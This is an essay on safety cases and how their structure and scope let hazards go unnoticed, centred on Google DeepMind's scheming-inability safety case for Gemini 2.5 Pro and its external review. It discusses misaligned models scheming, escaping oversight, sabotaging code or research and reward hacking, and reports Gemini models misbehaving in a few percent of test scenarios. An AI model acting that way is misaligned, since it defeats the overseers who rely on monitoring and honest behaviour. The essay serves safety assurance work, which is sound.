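# Structured and free-form safety cases: how the form of the argument affects which hazards are found

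## What are safety cases, templates and hazard identification?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. "Assurance case" is a wider term that also covers arguments about other properties, such as security. The developer usually writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a regulator or board of directors uses it to decide whether the system may go into service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this process and proposes it for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

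Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) links their growth to a series of disasters, including the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Railways, car makers, air forces and medical device companies now write them too. The results are uneven. An official review found that the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, had missed the key dangers. There is also little research on whether safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for such studies and judged the evidence poor, but noted that the effect of any safety activity is hard to measure.

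The developer who writes a safety case normally also chooses what to claim, where to draw the system's boundary and which hazards to discuss, and any of these choices can leave a hazard out. This freedom is a long-standing worry, and some engineers have proposed fixing more of the argument in advance.

### Hazards and the order of work

The basic terms come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, a guide for people who draft technical standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

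On an offshore oil platform, for instance, gas under pressure is a hazard. Its release is a hazardous event, and the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, gives it as an example in its entry *Hazardous Event*. The risk depends on how likely a release is, whether anyone is nearby, whether they could get away, and how badly they would be hurt if they could not. Many engineers use "hazard" more loosely, for both the gas and the release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that what AI safety researchers call a "threat model" corresponds roughly to a hazardous event.

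Safety work follows a usual order.

1. Engineers set the scope. They settle what the system is, who will use it and for what, and how people might predictably misuse it.
2. They identify hazards, which means listing what could cause harm at each stage of the system's life. Guide 51 names installation, operation, maintenance, repair and disposal. The results go into a hazard log, a record of every identified hazard with its causes, its rating and whether anyone has dealt with it.
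3. They rate each hazard by estimating its risk and comparing that with what society will tolerate.
4. They reduce any risk that is too high. A change of design that removes the hazard comes first, then guards and protective devices, and only then warnings and instructions.
5. They argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. In Britain the usual test is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", so that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained.

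The safety case sets out the argument of step 5, though specialists want developers to start writing it early enough to influence the design. Each step uses the results of the one before, so developers won't rate a hazard that is missing from the list or deliberately design a guard against it. The process is meant to be iterative, so they can catch missed hazards in a later round, but only if someone goes back and looks for them. ISO/IEC's explanation of "safe" is limited in the same way, to protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm".

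### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case has three basic ingredients. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or some other record that bears on it. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the larger claim. Hawkins works through a simplified case for a pump that delivers insulin to patients, and in miniature it runs like this:

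- Claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Argument: for every hazard in the hazard log, the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- Evidence: for each of those hazards, a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could bring it about).

Real safety cases have many layers of smaller claims between the top claim and the evidence, and most engineers draw them as diagrams. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). In GSN, claims are called "goals" and drawn as rectangles, while evidence is called "solutions" and drawn as circles. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which briefly explains how the smaller goals support the larger one. Three other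 symbols show context, justifications and assumptions, and the standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement".

In GSN, context notes attached to the pump's top goal identify the pump and define routine use and "adequately safe". Below the goal is a strategy, which is to argue over each credible hazard, and a note attached to the strategy refers to the hazard log. Hawkins's log has three entries (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), so the strategy leads to exactly three further goals.

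The British consultancy Adelard developed the other main notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), which keeps closer to the three ingredients. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* lets an author omit the argument box and link evidence directly to a claim where the reasoning is obvious to the intended readers. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published CAE argument about AI and cyberattacks because one of its claims rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. What follows applies to either notation, since GSN and CAE give an author the same freedom over a diagram's content.

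### Why the developer supplies the argument

That freedom comes from goal-based regulation, which *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) explains with the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put up a rail one metre high along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to keep people from falling over, by whatever means. An owner who builds the rail has met the prescriptive rule, and an inspector can check this by measuring it. Under the goal-based rule, the owner can choose a hedge and a warden instead, but the rule contains no specification to check them against, so the owner needs a safety case, which explains why these measures will keep people from falling.

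Penny and colleagues, of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and Adelard, preferred goals to prescriptive rules for several reasons. If a company follows a prescriptive rule and an accident still happens, the regulator who wrote the rule gets the blame, although the company is legally responsible for safety. Prescriptive rules also preserve the best practice of the time they were written, and can prevent companies from adopting anything better. And where technology is new, the innovator is better placed than the regulator to make the design safe. This last reason is sound about who has the knowledge, but it assumes that the people who know a design best will also look hardest for what is wrong with it.

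Goal-based regulation can fix part of the argument in advance. The scheme that Penny and colleagues were drafting for air traffic control software set four top-level objectives and left the company to supply everything below them. The company had to show that its evidence came from a known version of the software, that the safety requirements were the right ones, that the software met them, and that every requirement could be traced through to the finished program, with no other function undermining safety.

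Researchers have not settled whether goal-based or prescriptive standards make systems safer. Rae and McDermid (2012) compared the assumptions behind the two approaches in *Goal-Based Safety Standards* and reached no definitive conclusion. The regulation scholar Coglianese notes in slides that people use the terms "prescriptive" and "performance-based" inconsistently, and that systematic evidence on the merits of each design is scarce.

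### Five degrees of structure

Safety cases range from completely free-form to completely prescribed. Five steps cover most of that range, ordered by how much someone other than the developer has decided in advance.

1. Free prose. The developer writes an ordinary report and decides on its claims, its order and its hazards.

2. Free argument in a standard notation. GSN or CAE settles which symbols exist and how they may connect. The developer still decides what goes in them, so a case at this step is as free-form as one in prose, however orderly the diagram looks. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group concede as much: using GSN "does not establish the truth of that argument".

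3. Reusable patterns. An argument pattern is a fragment of argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. GSN has special symbols for it, such as a solid ball on an arrow for "repeat this branch as often as needed" and a diamond for "choose among these". A proper pattern also comes with notes on when it applies, what work remains after using it and what mistakes people commonly make with it. The developer picks the patterns and joins them together. How often this happens is hard to say: Habli and colleagues found very few reports of reuse, which they put down mainly to how few practitioners publish their experience.

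4. A full template. Here the argument for a whole class of products is nearly complete before development starts, and the developer adds product details and evidence. Wassyng, Singh and colleagues, in *Can Product Specific Assurance Case Templates be Used as Medical Device Standards?*, envisage one template for infusion pumps and a different one for radiation treatment machines, each with examples of acceptable evidence. They argue that if every case has its own structure, neither developers nor regulators can build up experience in spotting flaws. (The GSN standard uses "template" more narrowly, for a repetitive piece of argument that an author fills in from a table.)

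5. Rules that also prescribe the list of hazards. Guide 51 allows for this arrangement, in which the committee that drafts a product standard assesses specific, known hazards itself instead of leaving each manufacturer to find them.

Regulators have come close to the fifth step. *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes guidance that an infusion pump manufacturer's safety case should address nine classes of hazard: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological, chemical and use. The guidance recommends covering these classes "as appropriate", and the manufacturer still has to work out the specific hazards within each class, such as which electrical hazards its own pump has. Similarly, developers of the most advanced AI models who sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* commit to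 analysing at least four specified categories of risk, but they have to fill in the detail within each category themselves.

### Structuring the argument and structuring the search

Most of this scale concerns how the argument is organised. Patterns and templates fix how claims connect. The rules necessarily fix what the developer must look for only at the last step. A team can go through a system stage by stage, asking at each what could cause harm, and write up the results in plain prose. Another team can brainstorm for an afternoon and enter whatever came up into a tidy template. A well-organised case can therefore look like the product of a well-organised search when it isn't.

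*Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) gives a worked example of a GSN template for arguing that a piece of software is safe within a larger system. The author fills in a table of hazards, and the template generates a branch of argument for each. For an aircraft's fuel control software, the table lists fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion, so the argument has two branches. Each branch must also support the claim that the developer has found all the ways in which the software might contribute to that hazard. The template doesn't require a similar argument that the table is complete. Instead, an assumption box at the top reads "All system hazards have been correctly identified", and an assumption in GSN is by definition a statement that needs no support. If the author had left fuel exhaustion out of the table, the diagram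 would have had only one branch but would have looked just as complete.

Safety case writers can argue that hazard identification is complete instead of assuming it. Hawkins holds that the argument should demonstrate that the developer has identified every hazard, and Wassyng and colleagues include claims about completeness in their proposed structure, where each claim needs support. This is better because a reviewer can then ask how the developer looked for hazards and reject a weak answer, though the search itself still has to happen outside the argument.

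### Three ways for a hazard to be missing

Below, an omission is a hazard missing from a safety case for one of three reasons. The insulin pump can illustrate all three.

A hazard may be missing from a safety case because the developer never thought of it. Suppose nobody on the team considers that a phone lying next to the pump could interfere with its electronics. The log then has no entry for the hazard, the argument has no branch for it, and nothing in the documents shows that it is missing. Unless a reviewer thinks of the hazard independently, it comes to light only in service.

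A safety case's scope may exclude a hazard. The pump's top claim covers only routine use, as the treatment guidelines define it, so the case leaves out any danger that arises only in other uses, even if everyone on the team knows about it. Some exclusions are sensible because no case can cover everything, but people do not stay inside the scope. Wassyng and colleagues had heard of staff who removed a protective cone from radiation machines because they could not otherwise treat obese patients, a practice that developers tend to dismiss as unlikely. For AI, the boundary is often a threshold of severity. Feakins and colleagues discuss one influential framework that counts only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They point out that such definitions leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users. An attentive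 reader can at least see what the scope excludes if the author states it openly.

Or the developer may have listed the hazard but never assessed it. For example, the log may have an entry for infection with a blank rating, or a note promising an analysis that nobody carried out. This is the easiest omission to catch, because a reviewer only needs to compare the log with the argument. It is also where a template most obviously helps, since a template that requires evidence for every log entry will reveal which entries have none. The same template cannot help with a hazard that nobody wrote down unless it includes the hazard or prompts someone to think of it.

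## How can a developer's choice of argument leave hazards out?

Before filling in any detail, developers make six choices that determine which hazards a safety case can contain. They choose the top claim, what counts as harm, where the system ends, where it will be used and by whom, how long the case will hold, and how to break the top claim into smaller ones. Each choice excludes some hazards, usually for a sensible reason. The table shows how this might happen with an insulin pump.

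| Choice | A reasonable decision | A hazard that drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump delivers the dose the user enters | A confusing screen leads users to enter the wrong dose |
| Meaning of harm | Injury that needs hospital treatment | Frequent mild episodes of low blood sugar |
| System boundary | The pump and its own software | A fault in the phone app that sends the pump its settings |
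| Setting | Hospital wards with trained nurses | A patient alone at home sleeps through the alarm |
| Period of validity | Two years, the pump's expected life | Seals perish in the third year, in pumps still in use |
| Breakdown | One branch for each component | Two components work as designed but interfere with each other |

A developer could defend any of these decisions to a regulator, but problems arise if nobody states the decision clearly or if readers think the case covers more than it does.

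### Google DeepMind's case and its review

All six choices appear in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in May 2025, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues. It argues that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. AI researchers call a model with such goals misaligned. This is an inability argument, which bases safety on the model's lack of the capability to do the harm. The developer therefore does not have to show that the model has the right goals, which is harder.

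The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need two abilities. One is stealth, or skill at escaping oversight, at the level of the best humans. The other is at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing relevant facts about its own deployment and being able to use them.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The premises of DeepMind's argument are that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacks at least one of them. The conclusion, that the model will not cause severe harm, follows logically, so the argument is sound if both premises are true. A single route to severe harm that doesn't require both abilities would make the first premise false. DeepMind supported that premise with published literature and its own analysis of threats. For the second, it relied on five tests of stealth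 and eleven of situational awareness, in which the model attempted simplified tasks.

In April 2026, external reviewers published a review of the case, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers first read the paper separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they examined its scope, logic and evidence using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases. They also drew their own model of the system and brainstormed ways severe harm could occur.

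The review calls for some care because Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, created Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby and so has a stake in the method they praise. DeepMind may also have meant the case as a research exercise. The reviewers couldn't tell, and listed fourteen purposes it might have served. DeepMind cited the case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it played some role in the release. But the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks from AI, still described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", with no criteria for accepting risk.

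Barrett and colleagues nevertheless judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, and they set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. Some of the gaps they found may be gaps only by that standard. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind, and they found the case more explicit about its argument than most public justifications for releasing a model.

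### The top claim

A developer worried about one danger can choose among several top claims. In a sketch of safety cases for scheming, Evans, Kokotajlo, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) distinguish the claim that a model cannot scheme from the claim that it cannot cause harm by scheming. Under either claim, the developer only has to look for hazards that begin with a scheming model.

DeepMind's top claim was broader. In the diagram of the argument, it is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming, although the text mostly discusses severe harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording on purpose, assuming that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. But the supporting argument deals with scheming, so the broad wording makes the case appear to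 cover more hazards than it does. If the claim had mentioned scheming, readers would have known to look elsewhere for other hazards. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either narrow the claim or add arguments for the other kinds of harm.

They could not tell, for instance, whether DeepMind meant the case to cover harm from mistakes. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), also of Google DeepMind, do discuss mistakes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, alongside misuse, misalignment and "structural" risks, such as those that arise when many AI systems interact. Their strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment. They argue that structural risks often need a separate approach for each risk, and that standard engineering practices such as testing have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work about as well on mistakes by AI. This is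 a reasonable way to set priorities, but they concede that the good record on human mistakes is partly due to severe harm being "a very high bar". If less severe harm counted, the record would look worse and mistakes would be harder to set aside.

The treatment of misuse combined with misalignment was also unclear. Google's framework at the time assessed three categories: misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment. Barrett and colleagues point out that these leave out risks that combine categories. If one team writes a case about malicious users and another writes one about a misaligned model, a hazard that involves both doesn't clearly belong in either, and each team may assume that the other has dealt with it.

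The same problem can arise in the policy that sets out when a developer must write a safety case. Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels as an acceptable risk, and requires a safety case only for a model that reaches one of the "critical" levels. A danger without a listed level therefore cannot trigger a safety case. Google does say that it keeps looking for further areas of severe risk and deals with other risks through separate safety practices.

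### What counts as severe harm

DeepMind's paper gave examples of severe harm, including persuasion and cyberattacks, but no threshold. Barrett and colleagues found a fuller description in the work of Shah and colleagues, who define severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" but don't set an exact threshold. The permanent destruction of humanity is above the threshold, and a self-driving car crash is below it because fatal crashes of ordinary cars happen regularly. They hold that society, not DeepMind, should decide about everything in between.

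Nobody can check a claim if its threshold is undefined. There is some reason to leave it undefined, since a company that sets its own threshold may set a convenient one. But Barrett and colleagues had to supply a definition before they could continue. They chose a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, based on New York's RAISE Act and a scale that a British government security body uses.

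A developer could in good faith choose any of several harm thresholds, and each would produce a different list of hazards. As the reviewers report it, the New York law counts any incident that kills or severely injures more than 50 people. Buhl and colleagues, who concentrate on catastrophic risks, give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. An accident that killed 60 people would therefore count under the New York law but not under the reviewers' threshold, and one that killed 5,000 would meet the reviewers' threshold but fall well short of Buhl and colleagues' examples.

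A threshold for single incidents also leaves out harms that are small each time but very common. Shah and colleagues exclude regular harms by definition, however large their total. Buhl and colleagues note that safety cases may also need arguments about the diffuse effects of widespread use, but they set these aside because developers' safety policies focus on dangerous capabilities.

In April 2026, Google extended its framework to cover harm that is "significant but not severe", adding what it calls "tracked capability levels". It set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for AI research and misalignment, but not yet for cyberattacks or manipulation. Google gives no figures for "significant" or "severe", so an outsider still can't tell which term would apply to a given accident.

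### The system and its setting

The "AI model" in the top claim could mean the language model alone, or it could also include the software that makes it an agent by giving it instructions, memory and tools, the monitors that check its behaviour, and the people who approve its work. In DeepMind's argument, the system is mostly a bare model with human oversight around it. Barrett and colleagues grant that this suits an inability argument, because one can infer that the model cannot scheme if the model itself lacks the necessary abilities. A bare model is also easier to test than a whole company's way of using it.

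For comparison, the reviewers drew a diagram of a realistic deployment with eleven parts, including the people who set and review tasks, the software that stores memory and assembles the model's instructions, the language model, the safety monitors and the tools through which the model acts. By their account, DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. This matters particularly for situational awareness, which depends partly on the instructions, documents and stored notes the model receives. The full system might therefore have an ability that the model lacks on its own. Most of the tests also ran for a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over many sessions.

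A safety case with a narrow boundary also leaves out hazards that begin outside the model. Suppose an employee gives a coding agent far more access than its task requires, and the agent then makes an ordinary error that causes a large outage. The cause is how the employee set up the agent, not a hidden goal, and a case about the model alone has no natural place to record that.

DeepMind described the setting as "internal deployment", but its paper did not specify which teams would have access, for what tasks, or how anyone would supervise them. Barrett and colleagues couldn't establish whether "internal" meant Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android, Chrome and Gmail. If engineers throughout Google use the model to write code, its errors could reach billions of people who never use the model themselves.

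Google's framework now defines internal deployment as release to Google employees and counts some internal uses as high-risk, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Whether a release is internal or external still determines what Google assesses. For example, when a model reaches a capability level for misuse, the framework requires deployment safeguards only for external releases. Google's reason is that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. An outsider may doubt that, but can see the exclusion and the reason for it, and so knows what to challenge.

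### How long the case holds

For four months, DeepMind's conclusion also covered the "immediate successors" of the models it had tested. Developers need some allowance like this because they produce many versions of a model and can't repeat every test on each one. Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind had not tied the four months to anything measurable. They also pointed out that the case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, yet during those months the developer would be working to improve some of the skills behind them. Users want a model that plans well, understands its circumstances and can work out what people are thinking. Barrett and colleagues therefore wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

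A developer can limit a safety case by capability instead of by date. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with a safety margin that covers a year of expected improvements in prompting and supporting software, plus some additional training, after which the developer has to write a new case. Google now checks new versions of a model after each round of later-stage training. It repeats the full assessment before an external release if capabilities have risen enough to undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.

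Neither solution deals well with hazards that develop slowly. Barrett and colleagues describe an organisation that hands more and more of its safety work to AI, until the staff no longer understand their own systems and can't tell when something has gone wrong. This could happen even if the model behaves well. There may be no severe harm within any four-month period, and the harm may come only with a later model. A company could write a series of short-lived cases, each correct for its own period, without any of them covering the gradual loss of understanding.

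### The breakdown into smaller claims

In DeepMind's argument, every hazard has to involve both stealth and situational awareness, so there is no branch for a hazard that requires neither. DeepMind justified requiring so much stealth with a smaller claim about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." It reasoned that if ordinary supervision prevents all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage, an AI under similar supervision would need the same exceptional skill to do such damage.

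Barrett and colleagues put forward two historical counter-examples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers estimated the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone, though the headline of the report they cite gives £2.3 billion as an upper limit. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody in either company needed stealth to cause this harm, because they had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

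CrowdStrike's accident refutes the claim about humans as DeepMind worded it, at least by the reviewers' definition of severe harm. Knight Capital's accident does not, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The two cases show that severe harm can happen without stealth, but because both were accidents, they don't show how far deliberate sabotage would get under the same controls. They are therefore strong evidence against the broad claim in DeepMind's diagram, which covers any severe harm, and much weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming in the text.

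The reviewers also found omitted hazards in DeepMind's own sources. To support the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness, DeepMind cited a paper by Ngo and colleagues on how advanced AI might become misaligned. The same paper discusses failures that require no situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. DeepMind left out these failures, which did not fit its two-ability argument. DeepMind labelled its evidence for the claim about humans "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that drew an analogy with employees.

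The tests narrowed the argument further. DeepMind divided situational awareness into knowing relevant facts, using them and seeking out new information, but nine of the eleven tests were variations on a single pattern. Barrett and colleagues judged that the results moderately supported the claim that current models do not reliably show the specific behaviour the tests measured, but only weakly supported the claim that the models lack the awareness that would matter in real use. A reader who sees only the diagram could easily take the results as support for the second, stronger claim.

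Google's 2026 framework still combines stealth and situational awareness in a single capability level. A model now meets the stealth requirement if it can get around "basic oversight mechanisms", whereas before it needed the skill of the best humans. The level still doesn't cover harm that requires neither ability.

### Three threat models and no hazard log

DeepMind's paper describes three threat models, in which a misaligned AI model sabotages code, research or people's decisions. Barrett and colleagues considered these a useful start, but informal. They found no hazard log, no sign that DeepMind had followed a recognised method of hazard analysis, and no argument that the three threat models covered everything important. DeepMind may have such records but not have published them.

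The reviewers then brainstormed their own list as a group and picked four routes to severe harm to develop. Two of the four required no misalignment, and the reviewers concluded that "mundane unreliability" could be enough. The possible results they listed include worldwide disruption of Google's services, which DeepMind's three threat models do not mention. But the reviewers offered no argument that their list was complete either, and their ratings of how plausible each route was are their own judgement. The exercise is good evidence that DeepMind's three threat models were not the whole set, but it doesn't show how many hazards are still missing.

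It is also hard to say why particular hazards were missing. DeepMind's staff had written about mistakes and structural risks a month earlier, so the company knew about them and excluded them from the scope without saying so clearly. For the other missing hazards, an outsider can't tell whether nobody thought of them or somebody considered them and dropped them.

Developers may find it easier to question the evidence in their safety cases than the framing. In their review, Barrett and colleagues list twenty doubts about particular claims in the argument, and mark ten as ones DeepMind had already raised. Those ten concern how well oversight would work, how far an AI resembles a human employee and how much the tests can be trusted. Only the reviewers raised doubts about the scope of the top claim and the division into two abilities. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a small number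 of doubts about one case, and the reviewers compiled the list themselves.

### First reading and structured analysis

The reviewers credit Assurance 2.0 with enabling them to find important problems. However, all six had first read DeepMind's case separately, without a set procedure, and recorded their doubts and whether they thought it complete. In an appendix to their paper, Barrett and colleagues report that many of the concerns they later developed were "immediately evident" from these notes, at least once they had combined them. It was also already clear to them that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted the most at this stage.

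The method may still have helped. The reviewers had finished studying Assurance 2.0 only the week before, so they probably read the paper with its questions in mind. The structured work also turned loose doubts into specific objections that DeepMind could answer. But the reviewers didn't publish a count of the concerns from each stage, and no second team, untrained in the method, read the case. Their experience is equally consistent with the idea that six well-informed people reading separately would find most of the big problems in a paper like this one without the method.

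Some doubts from the first reading also got lost. At the end of the project the team found four significant points that the six weeks of structured review had not developed:

- The case is about whether the model is capable of scheming, and ignores how inclined it is to do so.
- It treats the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
- The need for stealth depends on effective monitoring being in place.
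- DeepMind calls the argument an inability argument, but relies on human oversight in a way that belongs to a "control" argument, in which safeguards keep a capable model from doing harm.

The reviewers attributed this to lack of time. But at least two of the four concern the kind of argument DeepMind chose, and reviewing an argument claim by claim may be a poor way to judge whether the developer should have made a different one.

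*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that the models misbehaved in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in as many as 8% under more adversarial testing. An inability argument, which relies on tests of whether a model can scheme, has no obvious place for this evidence of inclination. Google's 2026 framework allows a model's inclinations to count when the company assesses the risk from misalignment.

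### Why leave developers free to choose?

Even so, Buhl and colleagues make a serious case for letting frontier AI developers choose the argument. They cite flexibility, the knowledge that developers have and the speed of change.

The case for letting developers choose their argument is that different systems need different kinds of safety argument. An inability argument may be enough for a model with limited capabilities, but it fails once a model is capable of causing the harm in question. The developer must then argue that safeguards contain the model, that the model can be trusted not to use its abilities harmfully, or that other trustworthy AI systems have judged it safe. Nobody yet has well-established methods for supporting these arguments. If a regulator required the inability argument today, the rule would soon be unsuitable for the most dangerous models.

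Developers also know more than regulators, as Penny and colleagues said of innovators in aviation. Some of what a frontier AI developer's staff know is hard to pass on, even to a regulator with a right to ask. DeepMind's case somewhat supports this, because DeepMind's staff designed sixteen tests for a danger that is hard to measure and published them for others to use. Barrett and colleagues called the tests thoughtful, though they had doubts about what the results proved.

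Fixed rules can preserve outdated practice in any industry, especially one that changes fast. Frontier AI systems are also general-purpose, poorly understood and without standard designs, so regulators would struggle to write good rules and might be unable to revise them quickly. Buhl and colleagues add that rules have gaps, which companies can exploit. They don't think these problems rule out fixed rules in every industry or for every risk. They suggest specific rules where a risk is better understood, and expect regulators to turn good practice into rules as frontier AI advances. They based these conclusions on the literature on safety cases and regulation, not on a trial comparing safety cases with fixed rules.

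The argument for letting developers choose is persuasive for testing methods and kinds of argument, where a developer's knowledge counts for most. It gives much less reason to leave the scope of a case vague. Buhl and colleagues themselves want every case to specify the system, the intended deployment, the changes it allows for, the period it covers, its assumptions and any uses it leaves out. A developer can specify all of these and still choose its own argument. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on threat models, assessment scope and key assumptions in its chapter on loss of control. The developer also doesn't have to decide what counts as severe harm. Regulators that use safety cases typically set the safety objectives themselves, so a public body could set the limit on deaths while the company remained free to choose its argument.

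## Do confirmation bias and conflicts of interest hide hazards?

Critics of the freedom that safety cases give developers usually blame confirmation bias or conflicts of interest. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes. An author or reviewer of a safety case has a conflict of interest if they gain when others accept that the system is safe.

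Suppose an engineer designed the alarm on an insulin pump and has often heard it ring loudly in the laboratory. He believes it would wake anyone, so he never asks whether patients at home sleep through it, and he leaves that hazard out of the safety case. He could make this mistake even if he had nothing to gain from the pump. A colleague knows that some patients do sleep through the alarm, but her bonus depends on the launch date, so she leaves out the same hazard by limiting the safety case to hospital use.

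Confirmation bias and conflicts of interest need different remedies. A designer who believes in his alarm needs a reason to look for hazards, such as a different question or a colleague who doesn't share his belief. Changing his pay would do nothing. Asking for a more thorough search won't help when an employee has already found a hazard and has an incentive to hide it. Her company would have to change what it rewards, protect people who report problems, or let someone with no stake in the launch read its internal records. Independence alone won't cure bias, because an outsider may believe in the alarm as firmly as its designer does.

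In practice, confirmation bias and conflicts of interest mix, since people find it easy to believe what suits them. A finished safety case rarely shows which one led to an omission, because sincere and deliberate omissions look the same on paper. Telling them apart requires evidence of what people knew at the time, such as minutes, drafts and hazard logs.

### Leveson's argument about the goal

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a prominent critic of safety cases. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from around 2011, she starts from the premise that people can always argue that something is safe and produce evidence for it, whether it is safe or not. People also tend to look for and interpret evidence in ways that confirm their goal. If their goal is to prove a system safe, they will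 concentrate on the evidence that it is, even if they are honest and have nothing to gain.

The premise matters because a regulator learns little from evidence that the developer could have produced even if the system were unsafe. Suppose that nine in ten systems that reach a regulator are safe, and that developers can write a convincing safety case for 99% of the safe systems and 95% of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then raises the chance that a system is safe only from 90% to 90.4%. If developers could write one for just 20% of unsafe systems, the chance would rise to 97.8%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but much of the dispute is about whether the real share of unsafe systems is closer to 95% or 20%.

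The goal could also affect which hazards the authors find. An author who has to support the claim that a pump is safe will be tempted to test whether it delivers the right dose and skip thinking about how a nearby phone might disturb it. A successful dose test supports the claim, while thinking about the phone doesn't and may create more work.

The remedy associated with Leveson is to have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe rather than safe. If capable people try hard and fail, that is some evidence of safety. Barrett and colleagues worked this way when they reviewed DeepMind's scheming case. In her slides, Leveson goes further and concludes that regulators should not certify a system on the basis of an argument for its safety.

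Leveson (2014), writing in the thread *NYTimes* on an engineers' mailing list, preferred an alternative like MIL-STD-882. This US military standard requires developers to carry out particular tasks, including hazard analysis, and to plan how they will do so, but lets them choose the methods. She conceded that this was imperfect, but thought it better than setting goals before engineers had methods to determine whether a design met them.

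Leveson's example was a new goal-based standard for air traffic control that agencies and experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written together. The supporting analysis appalled her. Her research project easily found important cases that it had missed, and she thought the authors had pulled their probabilities "from thin air", particularly those about human behaviour. This shows that many experts can overlook hazards, but it is weak evidence of confirmation bias. The authors had assumed that accidents come only from component failures, and even an open-minded analyst who assumes this will miss accidents in which every component works.

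Habli and colleagues also consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases, though they dismiss some other objections as resting on false premises. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

### Replies from other engineers

Members of the University of Bielefeld's System Safety mailing list debated Leveson's argument in February 2014. Andrew Rae of the University of York summarised the discussion in six points. One, which he singled out as the point of scientific disagreement, was that an explicit safety argument may increase confirmation bias and so make good review harder. As Rae understood Leveson, the danger is that a regulator adopts the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of acting as their adversary.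 Leveson's slides, however, are mainly about the people who write safety cases rather than those who read them.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, objected to the term "confirmation bias". In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) uses it more narrowly, for when a person believes something, acts on it, experiences the world as if it were true, and ends up believing it more. His example was a local vicar who raced downhill to church on a bicycle with poor brakes, towards a road where few drivers kept to the speed limit. No car had ever been in the vicar's path when he reached the road, but Ladkin thought that one could be.

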